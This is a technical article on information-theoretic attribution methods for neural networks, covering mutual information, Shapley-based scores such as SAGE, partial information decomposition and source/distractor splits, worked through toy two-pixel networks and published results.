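# Information-theoretic attribution: measuring how much output information each input of a neural network carries

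## What an information score is meant to add

An attribution method scores each part of an input to a trained neural network, such as a pixel, a word or a table column, for its contribution to the network's output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) described this task as attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features, and dozens of methods now exist for it. Information-theoretic attribution methods score each part by an amount of information, usually in bits. A score of zero should then mean that the part carries no information about the output, and a score of three bits should mean the same in one image as in another.

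ResNet-50, for example, is a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. In Murphy and Shrestha's *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), it receives a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 input neurons, one per value. The network computes 1,000 real numbers called logits, one per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. If the photograph shows a locomotive on its tracks and "locomotive" gets the highest probability, an attribution method returns 150,528 scores for the locomotive logit, one per input neuron. Murphy and Shrestha add up the three colour scores of each pixel and draw the result as a heatmap.

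The simplest such score is the gradient, the rate at which the locomotive logit changes when one input neuron changes slightly. Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, accumulates gradients along a straight line from a reference image (often all zeros) to the actual photograph. Its scores add up to the difference between the logits for the photograph and the reference. Murphy and Shrestha call this property completeness, but "additive completeness" is a safer name because information-theoretic work uses "completeness" for something else.

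### The complaint about relevance scores

Suppose the heatmap highlights the tracks and leaves the locomotive dark. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) used this case to criticise the methods of the time. The network may really recognise locomotives by their tracks, or the heatmap may be wrong. Nobody has a correct heatmap to compare it with, and no existing method could guarantee that the network was ignoring the dark region. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) repeated the criticism and added that the methods produced vague "relative importance scores" whose numerical values meant nothing in practice. These doubts were reasonable, since several methods that pass scores backwards through the layers had already failed basic sanity checks.

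Most existing attribution scores do have a unit, typically the logit, but it is a poor one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, defines attribution for a scalar f(x), typically the logit of a target class. Most of the methods it covers take the difference f(x) − f(x′) between the outputs for an input x and a reference x′, and divide it among the input features. Adding the same amount to all 1,000 logits leaves every probability unchanged. But if that amount varies from image to image, the attribution scores change even though the network's predictions do not.

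The part about low scores holds up better, and a network with a single input neuron shows why. Let x run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and let the logit be (x − ½)². The output depends on the pixel, yet the gradient at mid-grey is zero, and Integrated Gradients, with black as the reference, gives a white pixel a score of zero because the logit is ¼ at both ends. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish three things a zero can mean: that the function doesn't depend on the input anywhere, that it doesn't depend on it in some neighbourhood of x, or that its slope with respect to the input is zero at x. For smooth functions, each of these implies the next, but a zero slope implies neither of the others.

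Schulz and colleagues instead offered a heatmap in bits. For VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, they showed a photograph of monkeys in which the faces got up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree got close to none. They said they knew of no other method that gave scores with units, and claimed that the absolute scale allowed comparison between models, inputs and regions of an image.

### Counting in bits

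An image of two pixels, A and B, can illustrate the quantities behind such scores. Each pixel is black or white with equal probability, independently of the other. A toy network outputs "bright" if both pixels are white and "dark" otherwise. X denotes the whole image, and Y denotes the output.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone observes it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The toy network outputs "bright" with probability ¼, so H(Y) = 0.811 bits, which is less than the coin's entropy because "dark" is more likely. The image has 2 bits, one for each pixel.

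*Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))].

Here H(Y|X) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. If pixel A is black, the output is certainly "dark" and no uncertainty remains. If A is white, the output depends entirely on B and one full bit remains. The average is 0.5 bits, so I(A;Y) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. Mutual information is symmetric and never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are statistically independent. This last property is attractive for attribution because zero mutual information, unlike a zero gradient at one point, describes the whole joint distribution.

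*Conditional mutual information* is what one variable adds for someone who already knows another:

I(B;Y|A) = H(Y|A) − H(Y|A,B).

Once A is known, 0.5 bits of uncertainty about Y remain. B removes all of it, so I(B;Y|A) = 0.5 bits. A's 0.311 bits and B's 0.5 bits add up to the full 0.811. But B alone carries only 0.311 bits, the same as A, so the credit B should get depends on whether the observer already knew A.

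Under the *data processing inequality*, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) whenever Z depends on X only through Y, so processing Y cannot create information about X that Y lacked. Suppose the toy network first counts its white pixels (0, 1 or 2) and then outputs "bright" if the count is 2. Pixel A holds 1 bit about itself. The count holds 0.5 bits about A, because a count of 0 or 2 reveals A and a count of 1 leaves it open. The final output holds 0.311 bits. The layers of a deep network form the same kind of chain, as Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) stress in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, so each layer can hold at most as much information about the input as the layer before it. Deng and colleagues apply the inequality in the other direction, to a signal they reconstruct from the output alone. That signal cannot hold more information about the photograph than the output does.

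Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also point out that mutual information does not change under any invertible relabelling of X or Y. Shuffling the pixels of every photograph in the same way, or replacing each photograph with its negative, leaves I(X;Y) unchanged. This makes bits comparable across representations, but it also means that I(X;Y) does not measure how complicated the network's rule is.

### What "the output" can mean

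A classifier like ResNet-50 produces logits, probabilities and a winning class, and the information about "the output" differs greatly between them.

Take the winning class first. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the photograph settles the predicted class completely and H(Y|X) = 0. Then

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − 0 = H(Y).

If the network predicts all 1,000 classes equally often, the total information I(X;Y) is log₂ 1000, or 9.97 bits. This total depends only on how evenly the network spreads its predictions, so it doesn't show which inputs the network uses. For example, I(X;Y) is 1 bit both for a network that outputs the colour of pixel A and for one that outputs the colour of pixel B. Scores for the individual pixels distinguish the two. For the network that copies A, I(A;Y) is 1 bit and I(B;Y) is zero.

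The alternative is to treat the softmax probabilities as real probabilities and to let Y be a label drawn at random from them. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, do this: they take the model to be a conditional distribution over labels given the input, and Y to be a draw from it. The uncertainty that remains once the photograph is known is now the entropy of the softmax output for that photograph. Averaging over photographs gives H(Y|X), and so

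I(X;Y) = H(Y) − (average entropy of the softmax).

Suppose a network predicts each of two classes equally often, always giving 0.9 to one class and 0.1 to the other. The softmax entropy is 0.469 bits for every input, so I(X;Y) is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits if Y is a label sampled from the softmax. If Y is the winning class instead, I(X;Y) is 1 bit. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant would push the sampled-label figure towards 1 bit without changing any predicted class.

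In *A Note on the Inception Score*, Barratt and Sharma (2018) report figures for a real network, the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. They were criticising the Inception Score, a measure of image quality that equals the exponential of this mutual information (in nats) for that classifier. The average softmax entropy was 1.97 bits on ImageNet validation photographs, 4.66 bits on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and 6.51 bits on images of random pixels. Since H(Y) cannot exceed 9.97 bits, I(X;Y) is at most 8.0, 5.3 and 3.5 bits respectively. The limits differ because mutual information depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the network.

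Their figures also show that the other term, H(Y), is hard to estimate. They report Inception Scores of around 64 to 66 for the ImageNet photographs, which corresponds to about 6 bits, not 8. They computed these scores on ten batches of 5,000 images and estimated the class frequencies separately for each batch. Splitting the images into batches does not change the average of the softmax entropies, so if the same network produced both figures, the missing 2 bits must come from H(Y). They warn that 5,000 images are too few for 1,000 classes.

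Y can also be a logit, which is a real number. Additive methods usually explain a logit, and Deng and colleagues, who define the output as Y = Φ(X) for a network Φ, test their method by comparing logits. A logit suits someone who wants to know why the score for "locomotive" was high rather than why it was the highest. But it is awkward for information theory, because the mutual information between a continuous input and a continuous output computed from it without noise is generally infinite.

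### Three questions that run together

Even with Y settled, a statement such as "this pixel carries two bits" can refer to the information that the data provide about the true label, the information that the input provides about the network's output, or the information in one particular photograph that the network uses.

The true label, L, is what the photograph shows, so I(X;L) does not depend on the network. Suppose there are two equally common classes, each photograph determines its class without ambiguity, and a network gets 90% of each class right. Then I(X;L) is 1 bit. I(X;Y) is also 1 bit, because the network is deterministic and predicts both classes equally often. But I(Y;L), the information the prediction and the true label share, is only 0.531 bits. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby use the ratio of I(Y;L) to I(X;L) to measure how much of the relevant information a network captures, which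 here is 53%. If the network instead split the photographs evenly by some irrelevant speck, the ratio would be zero, but I(X;Y) would still be 1 bit. An attribution that explains the network therefore has to measure information about Y, including when Y is wrong.

A high information score does not guarantee that the network uses an input. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) gives the example of a table that lists each person's height in both centimetres and inches. Suppose a network predicts clothing size from the centimetres and gives the inches a weight of zero. Both columns contain the same information about the true size. They also contain the same information about the network's output, since anyone who knows the inches can work out the centimetres and hence the prediction. I(X_i;Y) for the inches column is therefore as high as it could be, even though the network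 ignores that column.

The same work generalizes the example to a theorem about SHAP, a family of scores that averages each input's contribution over all orders of revealing the inputs. If a score has SHAP's defining properties, its values for the data and for every model that predicts the data perfectly can match only when there is nothing to attribute. *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (2021) distinguishes in practice between "data-true" and "model-true" explanations. On synthetic data, TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, was more data-true than Eject, a method that gives a score of zero to any feature the trees do not use in the prediction at hand.

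A regulator who cares about outcomes wants to know how much information an input carries about the output, while an engineer who wants to know what the model computes needs a different measure. Raskutti and colleagues point out that demographic parity, a common standard of fairness, requires the mutual information between a protected attribute and the model's prediction to be zero. A lending model that never receives an applicant's ethnicity can still violate this standard if postcodes reveal ethnicity.

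Mutual information is an average over a distribution. For one fixed photograph in a deterministic network, the input and output both have zero entropy, so the mutual information is also zero. Reporting bits for a single image therefore requires a set of alternatives. Deng and colleagues distinguish a global version of their question, over the whole distribution of X, from a local one, over inputs near x. Schulz and colleagues instead add noise inside the network. The number of bits depends on the choice of alternatives, just as the figures for Inception v3 depended on the collection of images.

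Schulz and colleagues guarantee that a region with zero bits is *not necessary* for the network's prediction, which is also a narrower guarantee than the one they found missing in the locomotive example. They add that the network might still use information from that region when no noise is present. If a photograph shows two dogs, either may be enough for the label. They acknowledge that their method may discard some of the evidence in such images, so a zero for the second dog does not show that the network ignores it.

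### The information bottleneck

Several of the methods use the information bottleneck, which Tishby and two co-authors proposed in 1999. It compresses the input X into a version T that keeps information about Y and discards the rest, by choosing the probabilities p(t|x) that minimise I(X;T) − β I(T;Y). A larger β keeps more information about Y. (Schulz and colleagues attach β to the other term, so their larger β discards more.) In Tishby's theory Y is the true label, but for attribution it must be the network's output or the class being explained. For the two-pixel network, the full image, the count of white pixels and the final output all hold the same 0.811 bits about Y, but they retain 2, 1.5 and 0.811 bits about X, respectively. The best T is therefore the output itself, or any relabelling of it, when β is above 1, and a constant that keeps no information when β is below 1.

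## How much of the information belongs to one input

In the two-pixel network of the previous section, pixel B carries 0.311 bits about the output on its own and 0.5 bits for someone who already knows pixel A. The information that input i carries therefore depends on what else the observer knows, and attribution methods differ in what they assume the observer knows.

### Alone, last, or averaged over every order

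The *marginal score* of an input is I(X_i;Y), the information it carries about the output on its own. The *conditional score* is I(X_i;Y|X_rest), the information it adds when all the other inputs are already known. The *Shapley score* averages the information the input adds over every subset of the other inputs that could already be known.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. It needs a value function v(S), the payoff that any subset S of the players would earn without the rest. For information, the players are the inputs and v(S) = I(X_S;Y), where X_S means the inputs in S. Imagine revealing the inputs one at a time and crediting each with the increase in v when it appears. Revealing input i after the set S adds I(X_i;Y|X_S), and in any order the increases sum to the total, I(X;Y). An input's Shapley score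 is its average increase over all d! orders of the d inputs:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · I(X_i;Y|X_S),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. With three inputs, the marginal and conditional scores of input 1 each get a weight of 1/3, while I(X₁;Y|X₂) and I(X₁;Y|X₃) each get 1/6. SHAP takes the same average of changes in the model's prediction.

Three networks with two binary inputs show how far the scores can differ. In "copy", A and B are always equal and the output repeats them. XOR outputs 1 if A and B differ. AND outputs 1 if both are 1, which makes it the two-pixel network with white as 1. Every input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in XOR and AND the two inputs are independent. The scores, in bits, are the same for A and B:

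| Network | Total information | Marginal score | Conditional score | Shapley score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AND | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.406 |

The marginal scores for copy add up to 2 bits, although the output contains only 1. For XOR, both scores are zero, even though the two inputs together determine the output. An input with a marginal score of zero can therefore still be necessary for determining the output.

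Conditional scores have the opposite problem. They add up to 2 bits for XOR and to zero for copy, because each copy adds no information once the other is known. Photographs are closer to copy than to XOR, since the surrounding pixels usually predict a pixel well. Nearly every pixel in a photograph can therefore have a conditional score close to zero.

But a positive conditional score proves that the network uses the input, which a positive marginal score does not. If the network doesn't use an input, the other inputs fix the output (or its probabilities), so that input's conditional score is exactly zero. In the clothing-size network, for example, the unused inches column has a high marginal score but a conditional score of zero. The centimetres column, which the network does use, also has a conditional score of zero, so a zero score doesn't prove that an input is unused.

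Shapley scores always add up to the total. They also have the strictest condition for a score of zero. No term in the average can be negative, so an input scores zero only if it adds nothing, whatever the observer already knows. However, each input scores 0.5 in both copy and XOR, even though losing one input removes no information in copy and all of it in XOR.

The problem grows with the number of inputs. If k inputs all repeat the same bit, the first input in each ordering gets the whole bit, so each has a Shapley score of 1/k. If the output is the parity of k independent bits (XOR extended to k inputs), the last input in each ordering gets the whole bit, and each again scores 1/k. Adding a duplicate column to a table also halves the score of a column that alone determined the output, even if the network never uses the duplicate. This weakens the claim that scores in bits are comparable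 between models.

### SAGE: Shapley scores over a dataset

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) turned the Shapley score into a practical method, SAGE. SAGE defines v(S) as the reduction in average loss when the model predicts from X_S alone rather than from no inputs. To predict from X_S, SAGE averages the model's output over the possible values of the missing inputs. With no inputs, the model always gives its average prediction.

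The link with information comes from the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. If the model's probabilities are the true ones, its average loss is H(Y) with no inputs and H(Y|X_S) with the inputs in S. The difference is I(X_S;Y), so SAGE gives the Shapley scores in the table above. Y here is the true label, so a SAGE score concerns the information the model can extract about the world.

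Real models do not have the true probabilities, so a SAGE score can differ from the information in the column. In one experiment, Covert and colleagues shifted the month column by one in the test data of a bank marketing dataset. The shift was reversible, so it lost no information, but the month's SAGE score fell sharply because the trained model treated each value as the wrong month. This sensitivity makes SAGE useful for finding corrupted columns.

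*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a version that suits attribution better. It compares the predictions from the known inputs X_S with the model's own output on the full input instead of the true label. If Z is a label drawn from the model's softmax probabilities, the value function equals I(X_S;Z) plus a constant, even if the model is inaccurate. The result requires averaging over the missing inputs in proportion to their probability given the known ones. In practice, SAGE uses a cruder rule.

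Even with the exact rule, a Shapley score does not show that the model uses an input. SAGE gives equal scores to any two inputs that determine each other, so the inches column gets the same score as the centimetres column even if the model uses only one of them. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) calls this a defect of Shapley scores in general. Covert and colleagues acknowledge the behaviour and consider it desirable in some cases. Equal scores suit the regulator from the previous section better than the engineer.

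Their main test compares all three kinds of score on real data. For each dataset, they drew several thousand subsets of the inputs, retrained a model on each one, and checked whether the sum of the included inputs' scores predicted the model's performance. Training a model on a single input gives the practical counterpart of the marginal score, and retraining without that input gives the counterpart of the conditional score.

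| Dataset | One input at a time | Leaving one input out | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.967 | 0.978 | 0.994 |
| Credit quality | 0.954 | 0.262 | 0.957 |
| Breast cancer genes | 0.872 | −0.037 | 0.861 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.487 | −0.454 | 0.487 |

The entries are correlations between the summed scores and the performance of the retrained models. Leaving one input out performs poorly on the gene data and MNIST, as expected when many inputs overlap. SAGE hardly beats the one-at-a-time scores, which suggests that XOR-like combinations matter little for these tasks. No method gets above 0.49 on MNIST, so adding up the scores of single pixels is a poor guide to how useful a set of pixels is. SAGE was better than the one-at-a-time scores at finding the most useful MNIST pixels but worse at finding useless ones.

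Marginal scores can mislead more seriously when the information is spread over a group of inputs. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, reduced each hidden neuron's output to one bit and measured its mutual information with the class in several small networks. In networks trained on MNIST, removing the neurons with the lowest scores did more damage than removing neurons at random. Single neurons in early layers had low scores because the class information there was available only from several neurons together. Within one layer, the scores were a better guide to a neuron's importance, at least in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. The study scored hidden neurons, but input pixels resemble an early layer in this respect because one pixel alone carries very little information about which object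 a photograph shows.

### Scores for a single case

All these scores are averages. For a single image, the corresponding quantity is the pointwise information, log₂ [p(y|x_S)/p(y)], where y is the output that occurred. It measures how much more probable y becomes once the observer knows the values x_S.

When AND receives the input (1,0), pixel A is white, pixel B is black and the output is 0, or "dark". Before anyone looks at the image, "dark" has a probability of ¾. Learning that A is white lowers this to ½, so A's pointwise information is log₂ (½ ÷ ¾) = −0.585 bits. Learning that B is black makes "dark" certain, so B's pointwise information is log₂ (1 ÷ ¾) = +0.415 bits. Learning both pixels also gives 0.415 bits.

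The Shapley score works as before, with the two possible orders. If A comes first, A gets −0.585 bits and B gets the remaining 1 bit. If B comes first, B gets 0.415 bits and A gets nothing. The averages are −0.292 for A and +0.708 for B, which add up to 0.415. Doing this for every possible image gives the following scores:

| Pixel A | Pixel B | Output | Total | Shapley score of A | Shapley score of B |
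|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Dark | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Black | White | Dark | 0.415 | 0.708 | −0.292 |
| White | Black | Dark | 0.415 | −0.292 | 0.708 |
| White | White | Bright | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A's four scores average 0.406, its Shapley score in the earlier table, but the scores for individual images range from −0.292 to 1.

A negative score means that the input was evidence against the output that occurred. White pixel A was evidence for "bright", but the network output "dark" because B was black. Changing an input with a negative score wouldn't necessarily strengthen the output. With B black, for example, the network outputs "dark" whatever A is. A's negative score comes entirely from the order in which the observer sees A first. If a heatmap clips negative scores to zero or shows only their size, its values no longer add up to the total, and it may present evidence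 against an output as evidence for it.

A word in a language model's prompt can be scored by how much the log-probability of the output drops when the word is unknown, and pointwise information gives this score a meaning. Suppose a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at a probability of 0.8, which falls to 0.05 when "France" is unknown. The log-probability of "Paris" then drops by log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Covert and colleagues show in *Explaining by Removing* that the log-probability of an outcome equals its pointwise information plus a constant, which cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. The 4 bits are therefore the information that "France" adds in this one case, given the rest of the prompt. The log-probability of a longer answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (the words or word pieces the model produces one by one), so a word's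 score for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for the tokens.

This reading holds only if the lower probability is the model's average prediction over plausible replacements for the missing word. Deleting the word instead can produce a prompt unlike anything the model has seen, so the drop in log-probability may partly reflect the damaged sentence. Leaving out one word at a time also has the same weakness as the conditional score. If the prompt mentions France twice, removing either mention may change almost nothing, so both get scores near zero. Shapley scores would split the credit between the mentions, but they require running the model on many versions of the prompt.

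### Scores for uncertainty

A score built on the log-probability of one outcome leaves out how the input affects the rest of the distribution. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) starts with an example in which Y follows a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z, where X and Z are independent. The best prediction of Y is X, so ordinary Shapley scores give X all the credit and Z none, even though Z determines how uncertain the prediction is.

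They compare several value functions that would give Z some credit. One is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full prediction p(Y|x) to the partial prediction p(Y|x_S). This divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to describe draws from the full prediction with a code designed for the partial one. Another is minus the entropy of the partial prediction, −H(Y|x_S). They show that the Shapley scores add up to the divergence between p(Y|x) and p(Y) for the first function and to H(Y) − H(Y|x) for the second.

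The divergence and entropy versions can disagree about a single image. For AND with the input (1,0), the divergence gives the same scores as before, −0.292 and +0.708, because the full prediction puts all its probability on "dark". The entropy version gives −0.094 to A and +0.906 to B. These add up to 0.811 bits, since the image removes all the initial uncertainty. Averaged over all four images, both versions have the same total of 0.811 bits. "Bits of information in this image" can therefore mean either evidence for the particular prediction or reduction in uncertainty.

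Watson and colleagues use a third version in their experiments, where v(S) is the average entropy of the model's full predictions over images that share the known values x_S. The scores then add up to the difference between the entropy of the prediction being explained and the average entropy over all images, so they explain why the model is more or less certain than usual. If a network outputs only a winning class, every entropy is zero and so is every score. Because the scores measure changes in certainty, an input that fully determines a confident prediction may get a score of zero.

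The results are encouraging on simulated data, where the correct scores are known. In one test, five inputs affected only the mean of the outcome and five others only its variance. Shapley scores for a model of the variance clustered around zero for the inputs that affected only the mean, and the reverse held for a model of the mean. When half of the entries in the data table were missing, the method still ranked important inputs above unimportant ones more often than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.682 (0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking). The evidence on images consists of heatmaps for easily confused digits, in which the upper loop of a 9 and the hook of a 7 reduced the model's uncertainty. These heatmaps are plausible, but the correct scores for those images are unknown.

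Like other Shapley scores, these take a lot of computation. With 40 inputs, each score averages over more than 500 billion subsets. Half of the total weight falls on about 0.1% of them, the very small and very large ones, so sampling helps. Each single increase measures the dependence between an input and the output in a specific context, and Watson and colleagues concede that averaging over all the contexts "muddies" this quantity.

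### Separating redundancy from synergy

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed to keep the contexts apart. Their partial information decomposition splits the total information into parts with different names. For two inputs there are four. Each input has some *unique* information that the other lacks. *Redundant* information is available from either input, and *synergistic* information only from both together. The parts have to satisfy three equations:

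I(A;Y) = unique(A) + redundant

I(B;Y) = unique(B) + redundant

I(A,B;Y) = unique(A) + unique(B) + redundant + synergistic

Subtracting the second equation from the third shows that A's conditional score, I(A;Y|B), is unique(A) + synergistic. The errors in the first table arise because marginal scores count the redundant part once for each input, and conditional scores count the synergistic part once for each input. The Shapley score is unique(A) plus half of the redundant part and half of the synergistic part, so it is the same for copy and XOR.

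But the equations do not determine the parts. *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach* (Wibral, Priesemann and colleagues, 2015) explains that, for two inputs, entropy and mutual information supply only three independent equations for four unknowns. For copy and XOR, requiring that no part be negative leaves only one solution, so copy has 1 bit of redundant information and XOR has 1 bit of synergistic information. For AND, the same requirement allows the redundant part to be anywhere from zero, with 0.311 bits unique to each input and 0.189 bits of synergy, to 0.311 bits, with nothing unique and 0.5 bits of synergy.

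An older measure, co-information, avoided the problem by giving only redundancy minus synergy. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) describes how researchers took a positive value as a sign of redundancy and a negative value as a sign of synergy, as if the two could not occur together. For AND, co-information is −0.189 bits under every possible decomposition.

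Calculating the parts requires a new definition of at least one of them. Williams and Beer define redundancy by taking the smallest amount of information that any input provides about each outcome of Y, then averaging over the outcomes. The two inputs of AND are interchangeable, so this minimum is what either one provides, and the redundancy is 0.311 bits. Synergy is then 0.5 bits, and neither input provides unique information. Wibral and colleagues report the same figures for AND under three later definitions.

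Two independent pixels can share information about the output because of the operation that combines them. A black pixel in either position guarantees "dark", so if both are black, each provides the same information about the output.

The definition gives a counterintuitive result for an even simpler network, one whose output just lists both pixels. Each pixel provides 1 bit about every outcome, so the minimum is 1 bit, and the definition gives 1 bit of redundancy and no unique information. The natural answer is one unique bit each, because the pixels are independent and provide different information. The discrepancy arises because the definition compares only amounts of information, not what the information is about. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that the definition does not capture redundancy satisfactorily and proposed a replacement based on geometry. Many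 others followed, and *From Babel to Boole* (2023) cites more than a dozen papers that develop measures of redundant, unique or synergistic information. A claim that a pixel has "0.3 bits of unique information" is therefore incomplete unless it names the definition used.

The number of parts is a bigger obstacle for neural networks. The scheme has four parts for two inputs, 18 for three and 166 for four, so a full decomposition over the pixels of a photograph is infeasible. It is more practical when each input is a large block of data. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, survey its use in models that combine kinds of data, such as images and text, where researchers ask whether the caption repeats information in the picture or adds to it. Even for these models, they list the growing number of combinations and the difficulty of estimating the quantities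 as open problems.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, settle for something narrower: how much one input adds to a small group of inputs that strongly depend on it, its neighbourhood N. Their Mutual Correlation Impact Ratio is

MCIR = 2U / (U + J), with U = I(X_i;Y|X_N) and J = I(X_i,X_N;Y),

where Y is the model's output. U is what the input adds to its neighbours, and J is what the whole group carries. The ratio is 0 if the input adds nothing and 1 if the neighbours carry nothing without it.

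For copy, with each input as the other's neighbour, both get 0. Sengupta and colleagues point out that statistical dependence alone cannot show which of two exact duplicates is the original. For AND the ratio is 0.763. For XOR it is 1, although they describe U as "unique" information and all the information in XOR is synergistic. They do not claim to separate the two kinds. The inputs of XOR are independent, so a search for strongly dependent neighbours would have no basis for pairing them. In a larger table the search could easily miss an input's partner, and then U and the score would both be 0.

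Dividing by the group's information also means that the score is no longer in bits. An input that carries a thousandth of a bit scores 1 if its neighbours carry nothing, the same as an input that determines the output by itself. Sengupta and colleagues therefore warn that the shared range of 0 to 1 does not make scores comparable across datasets. In their experiments, MCIR had its clearest advantage when they deliberately added near-duplicate inputs, the situation it was designed for. On real data, the comparisons with SHAP, SAGE and plain mutual information were mixed.

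## Completeness and minimality

Shapley scores and partial information decomposition divide the information in an output among individual inputs. Deng and colleagues instead divide the input itself. They write each input as x = s + d, where the *source signal* s is the part tied to the network's output and the *distractor* d is everything else. Both have the same dimensions as the photograph, so s is itself a picture. S and D denote the two parts as random variables over all photographs. Deng and colleagues ask for two properties, and state each in words and as a formula:

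- *Informational completeness*: S keeps almost all the information about the output Y, and D holds none of it. The formula is I(S;Y) ≈ I(X;Y).
- *Minimality*: S holds no information that is irrelevant to Y. The formula is I(X;S) ≤ I(X;Y).

### The link to sufficient statistics

S is a *sufficient statistic* of X for Y if I(S;Y) = I(X;Y), which is the completeness formula with exact equality. A *minimal* sufficient statistic is the coarsest one, meaning that every other sufficient statistic determines it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby note that exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for very special distributions, but one does exist when Y is the winning class of a trained network, because Y is then itself a minimal sufficient statistic of X for Y.

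Together, the two formulas define exactly this kind of summary. S depends on Y only through the photograph, so I(S;Y) ≤ I(X;S) by the data processing inequality. Exact completeness then gives I(X;S) ≥ I(X;Y). Minimality gives the reverse inequality, so the two quantities are equal. Minimality alone is a weak condition, since a blank S satisfies it.

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, applied these ideas to the representations that networks learn. They call a representation minimal if I(X;S) is the smallest among all sufficient ones. They also define a *nuisance* N as anything that affects the input but is independent of Y, and prove that any sufficient representation satisfies

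I(S;N) ≤ I(X;S) − I(X;Y).

If Y is a deterministic function of X, some nuisance reaches this limit. A sufficient representation is therefore free of nuisances exactly when it is minimal. In the AND network, for example, the count of white pixels is sufficient but carries 0.689 bits more information about the image than the output does. The extra information distinguishes the all-black image from the two images with one white pixel, although the output is "dark" for all three.

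Deng and colleagues' version of minimality can fail when Y is a label sampled from the softmax. The network from the first section always gives 0.9 to one class and 0.1 to the other, so I(X;Y) is 0.531 bits. A complete S has to reveal which class gets 0.9, which is a full bit of information about the photograph, so every complete S violates I(X;S) ≤ I(X;Y). Achille and Soatto's definition avoids this problem because it compares sufficient representations only with each other. From here on, Y is the winning class unless stated otherwise.

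### The corner pixel

Let S be an image that is black except for one corner pixel, whose brightness encodes the predicted class. ResNet-50 has 1,000 classes, so the pixel needs 1,000 distinct brightness levels. The distractor is the original photograph with an altered corner.

S determines the class, so I(S;Y) = H(Y) = I(X;Y), and S is complete according to the formula. S also contains nothing except the class, so I(X;S) = H(Y) = I(X;Y), and S is minimal. Yet the resulting heatmap highlights the same corner in every photograph, wherever the locomotive is, so it doesn't show where the evidence was.

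This is an instance of a general result. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) showed in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that if Y is a deterministic function of X, a copy of Y alone is an optimal bottleneck, and so is any one-to-one recoding of it. They also found that information quantities do not distinguish meaningful groupings from arbitrary ones. In an MNIST experiment, one nearly optimal solution had the digit 1 in one group, 7 in another, and the remaining eight digits in a third. Other runs with the same settings produced different groupings.

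Researchers who study representations often accept that different encodings can be equally good. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby treat two layers as equivalent if an invertible transformation connects them, even when their neurons encode entirely different features. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017), which uses the same definitions of sufficient and minimal, expresses "no hope of uniqueness". But an attribution has to identify particular pixels, so not all recodings are equally good for this purpose.

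Deng and colleagues' ideal objective, which minimises |I(X;S) − I(X;Y)|, doesn't exclude the corner pixel either, since the difference is zero. Their actual method does exclude it, because it fits S to the photograph by squared error, which neither of the two properties requires.

### What the distractor may keep

The verbal part of the completeness definition rules out the corner pixel, but the formula does not. Suppose the AND network has a third pixel, C, that it ignores. If S writes the output into C, the distractor D still contains A and B unchanged. I(S;Y) and I(X;Y) are both 0.811 bits, which satisfies the formula, but I(D;Y) is also 0.811 bits. This is possible because two signals can each hold all of the same information. To match the verbal definition, the formal one therefore needs I(D;Y) = 0 as a separate condition.

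Minimality causes a different problem for heatmaps. If the split follows a fixed rule and S is both complete and minimal, S can depend on the photograph only through its class, so every photograph of a locomotive has the same source signal. If locomotives appear equally often in the left and right halves of the frame, a source signal that shows which half contains the locomotive holds one bit about the photograph that the class does not. The signal therefore violates the minimality formula, even though it is the more useful explanation. Similarly, before Deng and colleagues adapted their source signals to individual images, the signals for images of the same class were almost identical.

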